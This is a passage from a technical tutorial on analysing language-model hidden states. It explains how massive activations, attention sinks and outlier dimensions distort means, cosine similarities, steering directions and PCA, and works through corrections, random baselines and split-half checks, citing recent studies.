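The sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are. A gate multiplies an attention head's output by a factor computed from the current hidden state, so the head can reduce its output without directing attention to a sink. Extra normalization reduced massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on late positions reduced the sinks but made the massive activations ten times larger. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these runs, so a new model can work without massive activations, even though many existing models break when these are removed.

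Gates don't always remove both massive activations and attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received about 30% of the attention. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest activation was 17,536 in a standard Pythia-410M and 378 in a gated version, which is still large enough to distort an average.

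Many recent models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun et al., 2026) found massive activations in all 12 public hybrid models it examined, including Qwen3.5, which has gates on its full-attention layers. The values peak just before each full-attention layer. In 1.3-billion-parameter test models, they fell to between 7% and 27% of the peak between full-attention layers when one layer in twelve used full attention, but only to between 78% and 93% when one in three did. Neighbouring layers in a hybrid model can therefore need different treatment.

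Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that models need massive activations. He trained models of 160 million and 290 million parameters with two residual streams, one for intermediate work and one from which the model reads its prediction. The second stream again developed a prominent coordinate concentrated on the first token. But the evidence is weak. In the 290-million-parameter model, that coordinate's average magnitude was only 7 times the median. The ratio was 28 in the standard model of the same size, but that model's coordinate was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it looks more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation.

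### Outlier features and massive activations

Sun and colleagues separated outlier dimensions from massive activations using a criterion from research on storing models at lower numerical precision, where Dettmers and colleagues (2022) call such dimensions "outlier features". A coordinate counts as an outlier dimension if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. A massive activation at one token in a text of 4,096 is far below the 6% threshold, which fits the lack of overlap between outlier dimensions and massive activations in the two LLaMA2 models.

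The separation may not hold for every model. *Transient Reserves* locates GPT-2's massive activations, with magnitudes around 3,000, in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Sun and colleagues mention that Timkey and van Schijndel found magnitudes of up to 3,000 in the few coordinates that dominate similarity measures in GPT-2. The two sets of coordinates probably overlap in that model.

A massive activation can also make an ordinary coordinate look like an outlier dimension. Suppose a coordinate is 3,000 at one token in 1,000 and 0 at all others. Its standard deviation is then about 95, even though it is constant across 99.9% of tokens. It is therefore better to leave out tokens with massive activations before looking for outlier dimensions.

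### How one token shifts the mean

Suppose the eight hidden states (10, ±5, ±1, ±1) come from a text whose first token has the hidden state (1000, 0, 0, 0). The mean of all nine vectors has a first coordinate of

(8 × 10 + 1000) / 9 = 120.

Subtracting this mean turns (10, 5, 1, 1) into (−110, 5, 1, 1). Centering should have removed an offset of 10 from the ordinary tokens, but it has given them an offset of 110 in the opposite direction.

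Subtracting the mean of all nine tokens leaves the eight ordinary ones pointing in nearly the same direction. It raises their average cosine, counting each vector's pairing with itself, from 100/127 ≈ 0.787 to 12,100/12,127 ≈ 0.998. Subtracting the mean of only the eight ordinary tokens lowers it to 0.

The problem is obvious from the vectors' lengths, which are 1,000 for the first token and 11.3 for each of the others. The average cosine before centering would not have revealed it, because cosine similarity ignores length. Adding the ninth vector raises that average only from 0.787 to 0.81.

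In a real model, the size of the shift depends on how many tokens are averaged. One token with the value M moves the mean of T tokens by about M/T. With the average value of 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B, the shift is 0.6 in a text of 4,096 tokens and 128 in a prompt of 20. For comparison, an ordinary hidden state would have a length of about 19 if its 4,096 coordinates followed a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 0.2.

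A difference of means doesn't reliably cancel the shift. Suppose the positive examples are 20 tokens long, the negative ones are 25, and each text's vector is the average over all its tokens. The first token then adds 128 to one coordinate of the positive mean and 102 to the same coordinate of the negative mean. The difference of 26 is larger than the norm of an ordinary hidden state, and it comes only from the length of the texts.

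### Which tokens to leave out

If a model normally receives a start-of-text token, it should receive one here too. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma models predict text worse without it. The token can also draw massive activations away from more useful positions. In Mistral-7B, they occur at the first period when there is no start-of-text token, but *House of Cards* (2024) reports that they move to that token when it is present.

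Every mean, pooled average and reference set should then exclude the start-of-text token. Excluding it loses no information, because its hidden state cannot depend on later tokens and is therefore the same in every text. If there is no start-of-text token, the first word takes its place and should be excluded instead.

Leaving out the first position is enough in some models but not in others. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that this reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A fixed list of delimiters may also miss some tokens with massive activations. Owen and colleagues found massive activations at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models. They found none in OLMo-2-7B.

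It is safer to check the values directly, by comparing each remaining token's largest magnitude with the median at the layer where the direction will be estimated. Every token that meets the criterion of Sun and colleagues should be left out. Tokens just below the threshold are also worth checking, since a value of 90 can still dominate an average over few tokens. The same rule should apply to the positive examples, the negative examples and the reference texts. If one set loses many more tokens than another, the texts probably differ in punctuation or layout, and it is better to match them than to rely on the exclusions.

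Using only the last token avoids the first position but not every massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, the period at the end of a one-sentence example is often the first period in the text, so it has massive activations even when the text begins with a start-of-text token. The last word before the period is a better choice.

One-word prompts have a similar problem when there is no start-of-text token, because the word itself is in first position. Subtracting one word's activations from another's removes most of the massive activation, but not all of it. If the largest value varies between words with a standard deviation of 141, as it does between texts in LLaMA2-7B, the difference between two words typically has an error of about 200 in that coordinate. Averaging 100 words on each side reduces the error to about 20, which is still as large as an ordinary hidden state.

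### Leaving tokens out without changing the model

These exclusions apply to stored hidden states after the model has run. The first token still takes part in the computation and serves as an attention sink, so the remaining hidden states are the ones the model normally produces. Setting the first token's massive activations to zero during the run would change what every later token receives from attention, and the direction would then describe a different and possibly broken model.

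Deleting massive activations can severely damage even newer architectures. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest values at the input of each full-attention layer in six hybrid models, average accuracy fell by 22% to 64% relative to normal operation. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing attention sinks made a model worse, whereas moderately weakening them improved its results.

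## Comparing hidden states and directions by cosine

After we leave out the tokens with massive activations, the shared offset and the outlier dimensions still affect cosine similarity. The offset makes all hidden states look alike. An outlier dimension determines which pairs look more alike than others, even after we subtract the mean.

### How the offset raises every cosine

Take two hidden states x = b + u and y = b + w, where b is the shared offset and u and w are independent deviations from it. The deviations average out to zero, and their average squared length is s². The dot product is

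x · y = |b|² + b · u + b · w + u · w,

and its last three terms also average out to zero. Each hidden state has an average squared length of |b|² + s². If the lengths don't vary much, the average cosine is therefore

A ≈ |b|² / (|b|² + s²).

This is the same relation between A and the ratio r as before. In the eight-vector example, |b|² is 100 and s² is 25 + 1 + 1 = 27, so the average cosine is 100/127 ≈ 0.787.

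The formula works well on real data. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) recorded hidden states of Mistral-7B for 169 demographic groups. The length of their mean was 0.95 times their average length, which predicts an average cosine of about 0.95² = 0.90. The median cosine between pairs of groups at layer 17 was also 0.90.

If the two hidden states come from groups with different offsets b₁ and b₂, the formula becomes

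A ≈ b₁ · b₂ / √((|b₁|² + s₁²)(|b₂|² + s₂²)).

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) derives this version for comparing images with text. It replaces the average length of a vector with an upper bound, so the estimate is a little too close to zero when lengths vary.

Averaging over tokens raises cosines further. The mean of m hidden states contains b in full, but if their deviations are independent, the squared length of the averaged deviation is only s²/m. In the example, two single hidden states have an expected cosine of 0.79, and two averages over 10 tokens have one of 0.97. Longer texts therefore look more similar to each other than shorter ones, whatever they are about. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) writes ρ for s²/|b|² and approximates the expected cosine of two texts with m and n tokens as

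1 − ½ρ(1/m + 1/n).

The paper treats a high ρ as high anisotropy, but a larger offset makes ρ smaller. Length affects the cosines most at intermediate offsets, because at any length they are all close to 1 when the offset is very large and scatter around 0 when there is none.

An offset can also be mistaken for agreement between sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. Researchers often compare the dictionaries of two training runs by cosine to see whether both runs found the same vectors. One variant builds its dictionary from cluster centers of the hidden states, which all contain the offset. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.362 between such centers at layer 6 of Pythia-160m, but only 0.002 when they first subtracted the mean hidden state. For the vision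 model DinoV2, the values were 0.298 and −0.001. Without centering, even unrelated dictionaries of this kind would seem somewhat similar.

Centering brings the average cosine close to zero almost automatically, because centered vectors add up to roughly zero and their positive and negative dot products nearly cancel. Brzozowski and Chung take the values near zero as consistent with centers that spread evenly in all directions, but centers that spread unevenly would also give values near zero after centering.

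### Why subtracting the mean is not enough

The eight-vector example shows what an average of zero can obscure. Relative to (10, 5, 1, 1), the vector (10, 5, −1, 1) has the opposite concept value but the same value in the outlier dimension, while (10, −5, 1, 1) has the same concept value but the opposite outlier value.

| Pair | Original | Centered | Standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite concept, same outlier value | 125/127 ≈ 0.98 | 25/27 ≈ 0.93 | 1/3 |
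| same concept, opposite outlier value | 77/127 ≈ 0.61 | −23/27 ≈ −0.85 | 1/3 |

Centering spreads the cosines out, but the pair that differs on the concept still has a much higher cosine than the pair that matches on it. Centering cannot change the order of any pairs in this example. The eight vectors share one length before centering and another after, so a cosine of c becomes (127c − 100)/27, which increases with c.

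Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 5 in the outlier dimension and 1 in dimensions 3 and 4. Dimension 1 has a standard deviation of 0, so we have to drop it. In real data we should also drop coordinates with almost no variance, or set a minimum for the divisor, because dividing by a tiny number would turn rounding errors into large values.

Both pairs have a cosine of 1/3 after standardization because each differs in one of three equally weighted coordinates. Even then, cosine measures only overall agreement. Comparing the dot products of two texts' hidden states with a concept direction is a better way to tell whether the texts agree on that concept.

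Brzozowski and Chung argue against standardization because it depends on the coordinate axes, which they consider arbitrary in the residual stream. Centering does not depend on them. The objection is weaker where training with Adam has concentrated large values in individual coordinates, because those axes are then no longer arbitrary for the data. It is stronger where the high-variance direction spans many coordinates, because standardizing each coordinate separately may not remove it.

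### Rogue dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet

Timkey and van Schijndel provide the classic evidence that a few coordinates can dominate cosine similarity. They split the cosine into one term per coordinate k,

CCₖ(x, y) = xₖ yₖ / (|x| |y|).

The terms add up to the cosine, and their averages over random pairs add up to A, so we can calculate each coordinate's share of the anisotropy. In the eight-vector example, dimension 1 contributes the full 0.787 and the other dimensions contribute zero on average.

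A coordinate can contribute a large share of the average cosine without having much influence on how the cosines differ between pairs. To measure that influence, Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the coordinates with the largest contributions and recomputed all the cosines. They report r², the squared correlation between the old and new cosines. An r² near 1 means that the remaining coordinates produce almost the same pattern of similarities, while an r² near 0 means that the removed coordinates had determined that pattern almost alone.

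The study used 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 500,000 random pairs. The four transformers date from 2018 and 2019 and have 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Word2vec and GloVe, which have one fixed vector per word, served as comparisons.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top dimension | Share of top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.485 | 35% | 74% | 0.853 | 0.684 |
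| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

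The paper also reports r² without the top five dimensions. For every transformer layer, these values match those without the top three dimensions to three decimal places. One of the two columns is probably a copying error, so it is unclear how many dimensions were removed for the last column.

In the last layer of XLNet, a single coordinate with a mean of 180 accounts for almost all of the anisotropy and variation. The other coordinates average −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates contribute about equally, so removing one changes little, but removing all three changes most of the pattern. The effect is milder in GPT-2's middle layers, where researchers are more likely to take a concept direction, but in BERT r² is already down to 0.34 at layer 6.

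After Timkey and van Schijndel removed five coordinates, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models they tested. They conclude that a few dimensions cause the anisotropy, and that it is not a global property of the space. This is convincing for those models but doesn't follow for every model. An offset spread evenly over all coordinates can give the same average cosine as one concentrated in a few, but removing five coordinates would then barely change it.

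The offset does not affect Euclidean distance, but a coordinate with a huge variance dominates distances just as it dominates centered cosines. At layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the three coordinates with the highest variance reduced the r² for distances to 0.002.

Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether the dominant coordinates matter as much to the model's predictions as they do to cosine similarity. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had a negligible effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, where zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one, but far less than its share of the cosine would suggest. A coordinate could matter more in a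 middle layer, because more of the later layers can use it.

Many rogue dimensions take special values at the first position or at periods, where massive activations also occur. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. Only one token in 128 was in first position, too few to explain the averages in the table. But unusual cosines in pairs that include a first-position token could account for part of the variation, and r² might be higher without those pairs.

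### Which correction agrees best with human judgments

Timkey and van Schijndel tested which correction makes cosines more meaningful by computing the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings of how similar two words are. They averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences and used 4,577 word pairs from four data sets.

Subtracting the mean helped in most models but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still had an exceptionally high variance. The eight-vector example shows the same failure. Standardization was the most successful correction and improved the correlation everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. All-but-the-top, which subtracts the mean and removes the leading principal components, was generally effective but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks helped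 in every layer of every model, though often less than standardization did. Ranking needs no reference sample because it uses only the values within each vector, and the largest value gets the top rank whether it is 3,000 or much smaller.

After the corrections, later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better. The final layers therefore already contained information about word meaning, although they had appeared to represent it poorly before the corrections.

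Newer work on text embeddings supports this explanation for why ranks work well. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that rank-based measures outperform cosine when a few directions hold most of the variance. Removing the top ten directions reduced this advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, because cosine improved. When ten random directions were removed instead, the advantage was 0.21. In models with already fairly even variance, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse, since those directions carried useful information.

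In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) used whitening, which subtracts the mean and then gives every principal direction a variance of 1. On one word-similarity test, whitening raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.263 to 0.620 for the last layer of GPT-2, but lowered it from 0.686 to 0.661 for word2vec, whose vectors were already spread almost evenly across directions. It also lowered BERT's score on a sentence-similarity test from 0.633 to 0.578. Whitening is therefore most useful when the distortion is severe, and can do slight harm otherwise.

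The same study shows how much the choice can affect a published result. It applied ten standard tests for social bias to seven models. Each test uses differences of average cosines to compare how close two groups of words, such as flowers and insects, are to two further groups, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 others gained it. An offset that raised all cosines equally would cancel in the differences, but uneven variance doesn't. In GPT-2, the association of musical instruments with pleasant words and weapons with unpleasant ones changed sign, from −0.87 to 1.05. The corrected result is more plausible in this case, but most of the tests have no known right answer. More anisotropic models did not always have more changes. RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had only one.

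### When centering makes a comparison worse

Robbani had survey data against which to check the cosines. The 169 groups were combinations such as "age 18–29 and Democrat", in six types (age with party, education with income, and so on). For each pair of groups, Robbani compared the distance between their hidden states with the difference between their real survey answers. Across all pairs, subtracting the mean hidden state raised the correlation. Within each of the three types tested, it lowered it:

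| Pairs compared | Original | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| all types together | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

Robbani explains the overall gain as an effect of scale. Centering made distances in different types more comparable but did not make the distances within a type more accurate, so the study uses the uncentered hidden states. The choice of reference could also have contributed. The prompts for each type use different words, so each type probably has its own offset, and subtracting the mean of all 169 groups does not fully remove any of them. Whatever the cause, a higher correlation over a mixed set of pairs does not justify centering unless the comparisons that the study is about also improve.

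### Comparing directions instead of hidden states

Centering changes the cosines between hidden states but not those between difference-of-means directions, because subtracting one mean from the other already cancels the offset. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) give an example of how different the two kinds of comparison can be. They studied models that generate text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they estimated one direction from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of images.

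In the middle layers of the model UniAR, random hidden states had an average cosine of 0.75 within text, 0.74 within images and 0.65 between text and images. The formula for two groups then gives a cosine of 0.65/√(0.75 × 0.74) ≈ 0.87 between the text and image offsets, so they are similar but not identical. Zeng and colleagues scaled the hidden states to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. This reduced the average cosines to 0.17 within text, 0.16 within images and −0.17 between the two. The formula gives almost the same between-group value, −√(0.17 × 0.16) ≈ −0.165, if the remaining offsets point in opposite directions.

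In this model, the happy-minus-sad directions from text and images were similar, with a cosine of 0.47. Comparing hidden states would miss this similarity, because the average happy image was 53 times farther from the average happy sentence than from the average sad image. Directions from text also steered images. In UniAR, concepts whose text and image directions had a higher cosine transferred better from text to images, with a rank correlation of 0.76. In the other two models, the same correlation was slightly negative and not significant, so a high cosine doesn't guarantee successful transfer.

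Outlier dimensions affect the cosine between two differences of means. Suppose dimensions 3 and 4 of the eight-vector example represent two unrelated concepts, and we estimate each direction from 25 positive and 25 negative examples drawn at random. Each estimate has a typical error of about √(25/25 + 25/25) ≈ 1.4 in the outlier dimension, while the true difference in the concept's own dimension is 2. If both errors are positive, the estimates are (0, 1.4, 2, 0) and (0, 1.4, 0, 2), and their cosine is 0.33 instead of 0. If the errors have opposite signs, the cosine is −0.33.

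Shared examples make such errors systematic. If two directions use the same negative examples, both contain the same error from μ₋. For example, if the two positive sets and the shared negative set are all random samples of equal size from the same texts, neither direction represents anything, yet their expected cosine is about 0.5. Directions that we want to compare should therefore be computed from separate examples.

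### Random pairs and the 1/√d yardstick

The natural baseline for the cosine between two hidden states is the cosine between random pairs from the same layer. Ono and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.821 (standard deviation 0.068) in the last layer of BERT, and 0.997 (standard deviation 0.003) in GPT-2. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore slightly above average in BERT and extremely low in GPT-2. Cosines near 1 have a skewed distribution, so it is better to report a pair's percentile among random pairs than its distance from the mean in standard deviations.

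Many papers use 1/√d as the typical size of a chance cosine between two directions in d dimensions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses it as a baseline for 768-dimensional vectors, where a cosine above 0.108 is more than three standard deviations from zero. This baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, but estimated directions inherit the uneven variance of the hidden states.

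The correct value is easy to derive. Let u and w be independent vectors with mean zero and variances λ₁, …, λ_d along the principal components. The average of (u · w)² is Σ λₖ², and the average squared length of each vector is Σ λₖ. The typical cosine is therefore about

√(Σ λₖ²) / Σ λₖ = 1/√d_eff, where d_eff = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ².

This effective dimension equals d when all variances are equal and falls towards 1 as the variance concentrates in one direction. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a quantum-computing paper, proves the same scaling for large d_eff. In the centered eight-vector example, d_eff is 27²/627 ≈ 1.16 and the typical cosine is 0.93, whereas the usual rule would give 1/√4 = 0.5.

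In a large model, even moderately uneven variance can make chance cosines much larger than 1/√d. If d is 4,096 and one direction holds 10% of the variance, with the rest spread evenly, d_eff is about 98 and chance cosines are typically around 0.10, over six times the 0.016 that 1/√d gives. Zeng and colleagues use 1/√d and count any cosine above about 0.03 as more than chance. Their values of 0.47 for emotion and 0.60 for color would be convincing by either standard, but values such as 0.07 or 0.08, which they place four or five standard deviations above zero, might be due to chance if the variance is this uneven.

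We can estimate d_eff without computing the principal components, because the average squared cosine of random pairs of centered hidden states is approximately 1/d_eff. Whitening brings this average close to 1/d. In the five 768-dimensional models that Ono and colleagues measured, the standard deviation of random cosines after whitening was between 0.041 and 0.048, not far from the theoretical 0.036.

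Researchers can also generate random directions with the same covariance as the hidden states. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does the equivalent for weight matrices. It multiplies random matrices by the principal directions of the centered data, scaled by their size, before computing the similarities. According to the paper, unrelated matrices can overlap considerably if the data vary along only a few directions.

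### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels produces random directions through the same steps as the estimated one, unlike sampling directions with the right covariance. We assign "positive" and "negative" to the examples at random, estimate the direction again in exactly the same way, and repeat this many times. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both methods and notes that directions with matched covariance test whether any typical direction would have the same effect, while shuffled labels test whether the estimation procedure would produce the effect without the concept.

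The shuffled runs must also repeat any search for the best layer or component. Robbani searched 1,024 attention heads for the one whose geometry best matched the survey data. With shuffled labels, the best head reached correlations of 0.34 to 0.46 in the top 5% of runs, depending on the type. A correlation of 0.4 is therefore unremarkable for the best of 1,024 heads, though it would be impressive for a head chosen in advance.

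With paired examples, researchers often reverse the sign of each pair's difference at random instead. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares the resulting directions with random directions drawn evenly from all dimensions and with ones drawn from the top eight principal components. According to the paper, directions made by reversing signs can remain aligned with the original.

Suppose each pair's difference is δ plus an error with average squared length q. Shuffling the labels gives the differences random signs, so δ mostly cancels when we average them, leaving a typical length of |δ|/√n for n pairs. But the errors also shrink to √(q/n), so the typical cosine between the shuffled direction and δ is about |δ|/√(|δ|² + q), however many pairs there are. In the eight-vector example, pairs that differ only in the concept have no error, so every nonzero shuffled direction lies exactly along the concept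 direction, forwards or backwards. Such vectors are much shorter than the original, so length is the difference to look for. If we scale them to the same length before steering, they may work almost as well as the original, and the test would wrongly suggest that the labels don't matter.

### Split halves

Chance gives a lower reference point for judging a cosine, but we also need an upper one, because even two estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine of 1. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) divides its patients into two halves, estimates the direction separately in each, and uses the cosine between the two estimates as the upper limit.

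The offset formula applies here too, with δ in place of b. If each half's estimate has an error with average squared length q, the expected cosine is

c ≈ |δ|² / (|δ|² + q).

An estimate from all the data has half the squared error of an estimate from half the data. If the split-half cosine is c, two independent estimates, each from as much data as the full set, would therefore have a cosine of 2c/(1 + c). For example, a split-half cosine of 0.65 corresponds to a full-data cosine of 0.79. If two different directions have reliabilities c₁ and c₂, the cosine between their estimates is the true cosine multiplied by about √(c₁c₂).

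*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) estimated directions for emotions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, then compared directions from one half of the speakers with directions from the other. The two directions for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". The two directions for "happy" had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between "happy" and "surprise". Here, a cosine of 0.60 between two emotions means that the data barely distinguish them, because two estimates of the same emotion are hardly more similar. For "sad", the cosine between the two estimates was 0.58 higher than the highest cosine with any other emotion. These margins also separated the emotions that steered the model's speech as intended from those that didn't.

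The similarities between emotions were also larger when all directions came from the same ten speakers than when they came from separate speakers, and the study attributes roughly a third of the similarity to the shared voices. A random split of the recordings would not have revealed this, because the same voices would have been in both halves. The halves should differ in everything the direction is not supposed to represent, such as speaker, topic or prompt template.

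Split halves can also rule out noise as the cause of a low cosine. In Zeng and colleagues' data, most directions had split-half cosines of at least 0.91, but the emotion and left–right directions from images in Emu3.5 and Liquid, the other two models, had only 0.45 to 0.84. Even a split-half cosine of 0.45 implies a reliability of about 0.62 for the full data, so noise would reduce a true cosine by only about a fifth if the text direction is nearly exact. The text and image directions for emotion in those models had cosines of 0.09 and 0.02, which are too low for sampling error to explain.

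## Running principal component analysis on activations

PCA finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, so whatever contributes most of the variance dominates the result. Depending on how we prepare the data, the first component can be the shared offset, an outlier dimension or the effect of a single token.

### Centered and uncentered PCA

Let G be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over n hidden states, known as the uncentered second-moment matrix. If we write each hidden state as the mean b plus a deviation, the cross terms average out to zero and

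G = C + bbᵀ,

where C is the covariance matrix, the same average over the deviations. For any unit vector w, this means

(1/n) Σ (w · xᵢ)² = (variance along w) + (w · b)².

Centered PCA finds the unit direction w along which activations vary most. Uncentered PCA maximizes that variance plus the squared projection of the mean activation onto w, so its result is biased toward the direction of the mean.

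Which of the two we get often depends on the software. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) compares the two usual ways to compute principal components. One starts from the covariance matrix, and functions such as R's cov() subtract the mean automatically. The other applies singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorization, directly to the matrix whose rows are the hidden states. SVD doesn't need to store a d × d matrix, but it doesn't subtract the mean, so without an explicit centering step its first direction maximises the sum above. A missing centering step is easy to overlook. In the paper's example with measurements of 150 iris flowers, both methods gave similar pictures after alignment, although most of the points had moved.

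Adding the same large vector to every hidden state and rerunning the function shows whether it centers the data. Centered PCA returns the same components as before, while plain SVD returns a first component close to the added vector.

### When the first component is the mean direction

*Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper, gives an exact two-part condition. Variation along b must be uncorrelated with variation perpendicular to it, and |b|² plus the variance along b must exceed the variance in every perpendicular direction.

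Real data rarely meet the first part exactly, but a result from Kim and You limits how far the first component can be from the mean. In terms of the angle θ between them, it becomes

sin²θ ≤ (λ_max − λ_min) / |b|²,

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest variances of the centered data. Kim and You suggest that more data make this kind of condition easier to meet. But the eigenvalues in their formula are sums over all examples, so they grow with n too, and the sample size cancels.

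The variance along any one direction cannot exceed the total variance, so sin θ is at most about r, the ratio of the spread to the length of the mean. For the token averages that Adler and colleagues measured in the last layer of GPT-2, r is 0.30, so the angle is at most about 18 degrees. At layer 13 of Gemma-2, r is 0.69, so the angle is at most about 44 degrees. The actual angle is smaller if the variance is spread over many directions.

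Some people skip centering, compute one extra component and discard the first. This works if the first uncentered component is the mean direction, because the second is then the first centered component, and so on. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the two nearly coincide in practice. The shortcut fails when the square of the offset is smaller than the largest variance. If the offset in the eight-vector example were 4 instead of 10, its square would be 16, which is less than the outlier dimension's variance of 25. Discarding the first component would then remove the outlier dimension and keep the offset as the first remaining component.

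Centering can also leave the first component almost unchanged. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) proves that, ignoring signs, the cosine between the first centered and uncentered components is at least as large as the cosine between the first centered component and the mean. If a rogue dimension dominates both the mean and the variance, PCA returns it first with or without centering.

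### The eight-vector example

In the eight-vector example, G is diagonal, so the components are the coordinate axes and we can read the result from the diagonal. The last two rows add a first token with the hidden state (1000, 0, 0, 0).

| Data | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| uncentered | 100 | 25 | 1 | 1 | shared offset |
| centered | 0 | 25 | 1 | 1 | outlier dimension |
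| standardized | dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie |
| with first token, uncentered | 111,200 | 22.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | first token |
| with first token, centered | 96,800 | 22.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | first token |

After standardization, every direction in the three remaining dimensions has the same variance, so which one the software returns as the first component is arbitrary. In real activations, the coordinates are correlated, so the variance differs between directions. The first component is then a direction along which many coordinates vary together, and it could reflect the language, length or layout of the texts as easily as the concept.

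Cleaning the data therefore rules out some wrong directions but doesn't identify the right one. In the example, the concept in dimension 3 and the ordinary variation in dimension 4 have identical statistics, so telling them apart requires more information. Labels provide it, because the difference of means is (0, 0, 2, 0), which lies entirely in dimension 3. Matched pairs also provide it, since (10, 5, 1, 1) minus (10, 5, −1, 1) gives the same vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering is more successful when the differences from individual pairs point in a similar direction to their mean.

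A carefully restricted data set can partly replace labels. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, samples 30 completions of the same prompt, averages each completion's layer-21 hidden states, and runs centered PCA on the 30 averages. Fixing the prompt removes much of the variation in topic, so differences in style are more likely to dominate. In an earlier evaluation of this approach on Qwen3.5-4B, eight annotators made 245 requests for stylistic controls across 20 prompts. About 73% of the top two components matched something the annotators had asked for, but the components covered only 44% of the requests. Each component still needs a label. *DimSteer* displays the variance each component explains, but states that this does not guarantee the component is meaningful.

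### How one token takes over the first component

If one token lies at a distance Δ from the mean of the other T − 1 tokens, it adds a variance of

(T − 1)Δ²/T² ≈ Δ²/T

along the line between them. In the example this is 8 × 990²/81 = 96,800, or 99.98% of the total variance. Centering doesn't help, because it moves all the tokens together and leaves the distance between them unchanged.

The effect on PCA is much larger than the effect on the mean because it grows with the square of Δ rather than with Δ. In LLaMA2-7B, a massive activation of 2,557 shifts the mean of a 4,096-token text by only 0.6. But it adds about 1,600 to the variance, while an ordinary hidden state with a length of 19 has a squared length of about 360. The single token therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the variance, so PCA may need a much longer text than the mean does.

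Delisle and Tan measured the first principal component's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. After centering, the share was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in GPT-2 and 70% in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest of the ten. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B it was 93% to 94% at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer.

When one component holds almost all the variance, "variance explained" is a poor measure of quality. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. PCA has the same problem. If the first component holds 99.9% of the variance and the first ten hold 99.95%, the other nine explain only half of the remaining variance.

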